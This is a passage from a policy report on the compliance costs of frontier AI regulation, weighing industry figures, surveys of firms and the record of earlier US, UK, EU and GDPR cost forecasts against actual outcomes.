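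## What firms report, and how earlier cost forecasts turned out

Most estimates of the cost of frontier AI laws rely on assumed hours, wages and counts. Firms' reports of their own spending could replace some of those assumptions, but many firms don't know what they spend, and those that do often have a stake in the answer. The record of older forecasts is more informative. In the best-known comparison, US agencies overestimated the total cost of half the rules it covered and underestimated about a tenth. The errors often arose because agencies misjudged how much change a rule would cause, rather than what each change would cost.

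### Where two industry figures come from

Bonefeld-Dahl's figure of €3.3 billion a year for the AI Act comes from DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association she heads. DIGITALEUROPE's *Removing Regulatory Burden for a More Competitive and Resilient Europe* (2025) attributes the figure in a footnote to the 2021 study by Renda and colleagues, assuming that the law covers 10% of AI products. The figure is therefore an old forecast rather than spending that companies reported.

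The association also seems to have used the wrong total. With 10% of products covered, the study's highest estimate for the EU in 2025 is €726 million. The study assumed that the EU would make up 22% of the world AI market, so the same calculation for the whole world gives:

**€726 million ÷ 22% = €3.3 billion**

DIGITALEUROPE doesn't explain how it got its figure, but the match is probably not a coincidence. If the figure is the worldwide total, it is more than four times the study's estimate for the EU.

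The association's other well-known figure does come from companies. In October 2024 it surveyed its members about their legal and compliance costs in Europe, and the 109 that took part reported a 13% increase over five years (six years, according to Bonefeld-Dahl). The survey covered all kinds of regulation and took place ten months before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began, so it could have captured at most some early preparation for them.

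A 13% increase over five years is about 2.5% a year, which ordinary pay rises for lawyers and compliance staff could explain if the members didn't adjust for inflation. The percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing what firms spent before. It would raise total costs by 0.26% at a firm that used to spend 2% of its budget on compliance, and by 1.3% at one that used to spend 10%.

On 12 March 2026, while EU lawmakers were negotiating the amendments to the AI Act, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) gave a much larger figure, warning that regulatory compliance may now cost the EU economy around €500 billion a year. A footnote in Bonefeld-Dahl's article, published the next day, explains that the association scaled a 2014 estimate to the current size of the economy. This assumes that the burden has grown in step with the economy, which a new estimate would need to test.

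### What firms know about their own costs

Many firms couldn't give a reliable cost figure even if they wanted to. In 2013, the consultancy London Economics surveyed 506 UK businesses about the EU's planned privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). According to the law firm Hunton's article *UK ICO Report Highlights Uncertainty on Cost of Data Protection Reform*, 87% could not estimate what the law would cost them, and 82% could not quantify their current data protection spending, which they would need to know to work out the added cost.

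Interviews can reveal which costs firms notice. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, held in September and October 2025. Companies complained of high compliance costs, repetitive documentation and a disproportionate burden on smaller firms. Other themes suggest lower costs, including compliance as a competitive advantage and "calculated non-compliance", in which a company decides that ignoring a rule is worth the risk. Such a company spends little on the rule, however expensive compliance would be.

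Hacker and colleagues chose participants to represent a range of views, which is a sensible way to identify problems but not to estimate an average cost. They included companies that develop or work with general-purpose AI, but the interviews are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether any were frontier developers. The German AI Association supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks, which may have made companies with complaints easier to find. The study also included civil society organisations, which industry surveys usually leave out.

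Staff numbers are more useful than general complaints. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE describes a health technology company with ten full-time employees who work only on NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law. Their pay and related purchases account for about 5% of the company's worldwide cybersecurity budget. An IT consultancy with about 2,300 employees has a team of seven for the same law and pays €100,000 a year for outside audits. The numbers are plausible, but DIGITALEUROPE picked the two unnamed companies to illustrate a case for cutting the rules. It also doesn't show how many of the 17 employees would have worked on security anyway.

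Frontier developers have disclosed a few such numbers since their duties began. Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability teams, and OpenAI's monitoring takes 20% extra computing. Neither number shows how much of the work a law would have required.

Even an honest accountant would find it difficult to separate legally required work from voluntary work. The hypothetical team of 50 evaluators, for example, costs $15.7 million a year. A developer could truthfully report the whole sum as a compliance cost, because the EU requires evaluations. It could also truthfully report only the time spent on paperwork for New York, which costs at most $815,000 in the first year. The first figure is 19 times the second.

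A developer's choice to report its total safety spending or only the extra cost of the law probably depends on the audience. Before a vote on a new duty, a high figure helps the case against it. A developer that advertises its safety work has a reason to describe the extra cost as low, since it claims to do most of the work already. The same company may want its total safety budget to look large. A high total and a low extra cost can both be accurate, so a reader has to check which one the company is reporting.

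### Forecasts for older rules

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) is the classic comparison of forecasts with outcomes. It compares regulators' forecasts of direct costs for 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety in the United States, with later studies of the same rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

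The other 11 were not necessarily accurate. An earlier version, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), covers 25 rules and gives a fuller breakdown: 12 forecasts were too high, two too low, five about right, and six impossible to classify. A forecast counted as about right if the later cost was within 25% of it or within the range the regulator gave.

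The two main federal agencies in the sample, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the workplace safety agency OSHA, overestimated costs per unit (for example, per tonne of pollutant removed) as often as they underestimated them. The 1999 version found six cases of each. Both agencies still tended to overestimate total costs, because their rules achieved less than expected.

A forecast of total cost can be right even when the estimates used to calculate it are wrong. In an example from Harrington and colleagues, a regulator expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million in total. If 200 plants have to act and each spends $100,000, the total is still $20 million.

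Forecasts of unit costs were too high for at least seven of the eight rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. The three frontier AI laws don't use such incentives, so the ordinary EPA and OSHA rules are a better guide to them.

*Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) reviewed ten surveys of this kind. They include the one from 2000, a 2005 review by the White House budget office (OMB), and two 2006 studies, one of UK rules and one of EU environmental directives.

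| Review | Rules | Too high | Too low | About right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11, including any that were unclear |
| OMB, 2005 | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| UK rules, 2006 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| EU directives, 2006 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

(Simpson gives 15 overestimates for the 2000 study, but that would make 29 rules.)

The OMB review, the largest, found a much weaker tendency to overestimate costs. Nine of its cases came from the 2000 study, so the two aren't independent. None of the reviews used a random sample. Researchers study rules they can find data for, and they may prefer those where the forecast was badly wrong.

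Industry's forecasts were worse than the regulators'. Simpson describes a 1997 study that focused on industry estimates for 12 environmental and workplace rules. The estimates for all 12 were too high, and 11 were more than double the later cost. This is a reason to be cautious about trade associations' claim that the Commerce Department's estimate of 5,000 hours was far too low, although it doesn't show that the associations were wrong.

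Simpson, who worked at the EPA, argues that even a large majority of overestimates doesn't prove bias. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150. A forecast of 100 is then correct on average, but the average ratio of forecast to outcome is:

**½ × 100/50 + ½ × 100/150 = 1.33**

This makes the forecasts look a third too high. Also, if many rules cost somewhat less than expected and a few cost far more, most forecasts will be too high even if they are right on average.

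He tested this on the 18 rules for which he could find comparable totals, and could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased. With so few rules, the test could easily have missed a moderate bias. The forecasts also varied widely, from about a fifth of the later cost to 11 times that cost. An analyst therefore shouldn't mark an official estimate down by a standard percentage, because the error for any one rule could be large in either direction.

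A more recent review, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), examined 28 studies of 13 major EPA rules to see why cost forecasts go wrong. For nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in a substantially different way than the agency had expected. Only a few of the studies provided evidence on total cost, even with years of hindsight.

### Errors in burden hours

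Estimates in working hours have been tested less. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 of them, the 50 largest from each of four agencies. Its report, *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018), found that 76 of the 200 didn't convert the hours into dollars. OMB is supposed to require the conversion, but it had approved all 76. Rinehart points out that the Commerce Department's estimate for AI developers didn't convert hours into dollars either.

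The auditors also found arithmetic errors and inconsistent figures at three of the four agencies. One estimate was up to $270 million too low, and another was more than 12 million hours too high. Neither the agencies nor OMB caught these mistakes in review. The mistakes were in some of the federal government's largest information requests, so reviewers are unlikely to check a 5,000-hour estimate for a handful of AI companies more closely.

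Agencies rarely asked the people who would do the work how many hours it would take. Their documents show that they consulted the public about the hours, beyond publishing the official notice, for only six of the 200 requests. The tax agency was an exception and surveyed taxpayers to help estimate the burden of its two largest forms. A similar survey would be easy for the frontier AI laws because they cover so few companies.

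GAO examined the methods and calculations behind burden estimates rather than timing people at work. Its findings show that these estimates can be carelessly made, but not whether they are generally too high or too low.

### Forecasts and outcomes for the GDPR

The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, may be a closer comparison than pollution rules because it also applies to technology companies and requires risk assessments as well as changes in conduct.

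Before lawmakers adopted the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), officials disagreed about whether it would save or cost money. The European Commission expected it to save businesses €2.3 billion a year, because one set of rules would apply across the EU. The UK's Ministry of Justice expected it to cost the UK alone £100 million to £360 million a year. In a 2012 statement quoted in Hunton's *UK Concerned About Economic Impact of European Data Protection Reform Proposals*, the ministry said the burdens would "far outweigh" the benefits.

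It is hard to say who was right, because later researchers measured different things. The advisory firms that commented actively on the law in 2017 and 2018 also did little to assess it afterwards, as *It may be a pain in the backside but…* (2021) notes.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed measurement, using seven years of records from a global cloud-computing company. It found that EU firms cut the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15%, relative to similar US firms. From these changes, it inferred that the law had the same effect as a 22% rise in the cost of data. Data is a small share of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by only 0.1–0.6%.

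ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies* reports slightly different numbers for the same research: about 20% for the cost of data and 4% for the cost of producing information, which includes computing. Whether the law looks expensive therefore depends on the denominator, as it does with evaluation costs.

Frey and Presidente found that EU technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% but their sales didn't fall, according to CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a discussion paper by the French data protection authority. DIGITALEUROPE cites a much larger loss of 15% for small technology firms, a figure it attributes to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Both figures could be right if small firms suffered far more than large ones. CNIL, which enforces the GDPR in France, also accepts that large companies find compliance easier because they have more resources.

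Surveys of GDPR spending are less convincing. Those ITPro mentions put the typical cost at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized companies and $70 million for large ones. But the average small or medium-sized company in the EU adds only about €174,000 of value a year, according to the Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act. The survey figure for these companies is roughly nine times that, so it can't be typical of small firms. It probably reflects medium-sized companies with unusually large amounts of personal data.

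Comparisons between EU and US firms can understate the cost of complying with the GDPR. Many US companies also changed their practices because of it, so some of the firms researchers use as a baseline had compliance costs too. A future study of the AI Act would have the same problem, since a developer that tests a model for the EU will usually sell the same model elsewhere.

High compliance costs for some firms can exist alongside weak enforcement in the same country, although CNIL argues that the two can't both be true and that critics therefore can't complain of both. A careful company may spend a lot on following the law while its competitor ignores it and pays nothing. The average cost would then be low, but the careful company would still have a reasonable complaint.

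### Which errors are likely for frontier AI

The best-known cause of overestimates is that firms find cheaper ways to comply. Harrington and colleagues mention a forecast that a limit on a toxic chemical in beef would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. The farmers adapted and had to destroy only three. Early industry estimates for cutting sulphur dioxide from power stations reached $1,500 a ton, but by the late 1990s permits sold for about $150 a ton.

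Something similar has already happened with AI safeguards. Anthropic's first filter against weapons misuse required more than 20 times as much extra computing as its 2026 successor, so a forecast based on the first filter would have been too high by the same factor.

Cheaper methods may reduce the cost of AI testing by less than they reduce the cost of meeting pollution limits. A pollution limit usually stays the same while the technology improves, so the cost of meeting it falls, but the EU's state-of-the-art standard for evaluations rises as researchers invent better tests.

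Cost forecasts also turn out too high when firms comply only partially. When OSHA limited emissions from coke ovens in 1976, industry spent far less than the agency expected, mainly because many plants didn't fully comply. Harrington and colleagues stress that workers also got less protection than the forecast assumed. A frontier developer would find it harder to ignore a duty completely, because the AI Office has only about a dozen companies to watch. But words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" leave room for developers to do a cheap version of the required work, especially in the first years of enforcement.

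A wrong count can make a total cost estimate too high or too low. For frontier AI, the number of models is uncertain. Estimates for the state laws will be too high if the largest training runs keep growing slowly, and too low if a new method lets many small companies train frontier models.

Analysts can also misjudge what would have happened without the law. Forecasts for the US sulphur dioxide rules missed about two million tons of reductions that would have happened anyway, partly because railway deregulation made cleaner coal cheaper to transport. An estimate for the AI Act would be too high in the same way if it included what developers spend on security after a break-in.

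Omitted costs, by contrast, make estimates too low, and for frontier developers they may be the largest source of error. US agencies usually left out the costs of managers' time, disruptions to production and reduced investment. The Future Society's estimate and the estimates in burden hours both leave out security, delay and filters. An itemised estimate for one developer is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Estimates that take a fixed percentage of a model's cost are an exception, because they can be far too high for the largest models.

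A law can change after someone has estimated its cost. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of 12 US rules in which regulators made cost-saving changes to all 12 before they were final, and they suspect that agencies often fail to update their estimates. New York dropped the annual audit from the RAISE Act after Rinehart had used chatbots to produce cost estimates that included it. But the EU added to costs when it replaced Article 28b with duties that include incident reporting, so we can't predict whether a change will raise or lower the cost.

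The small number of frontier AI developers is another source of error, one that cost estimates for most older rules didn't have. When a rule covers thousands of plants, errors about individual plants partly cancel out, but errors about 12 developers may not. If one developer had to spend an unforeseen $100 million on security, the middle estimate of $448 million for testing by all 12 would rise by 22%.
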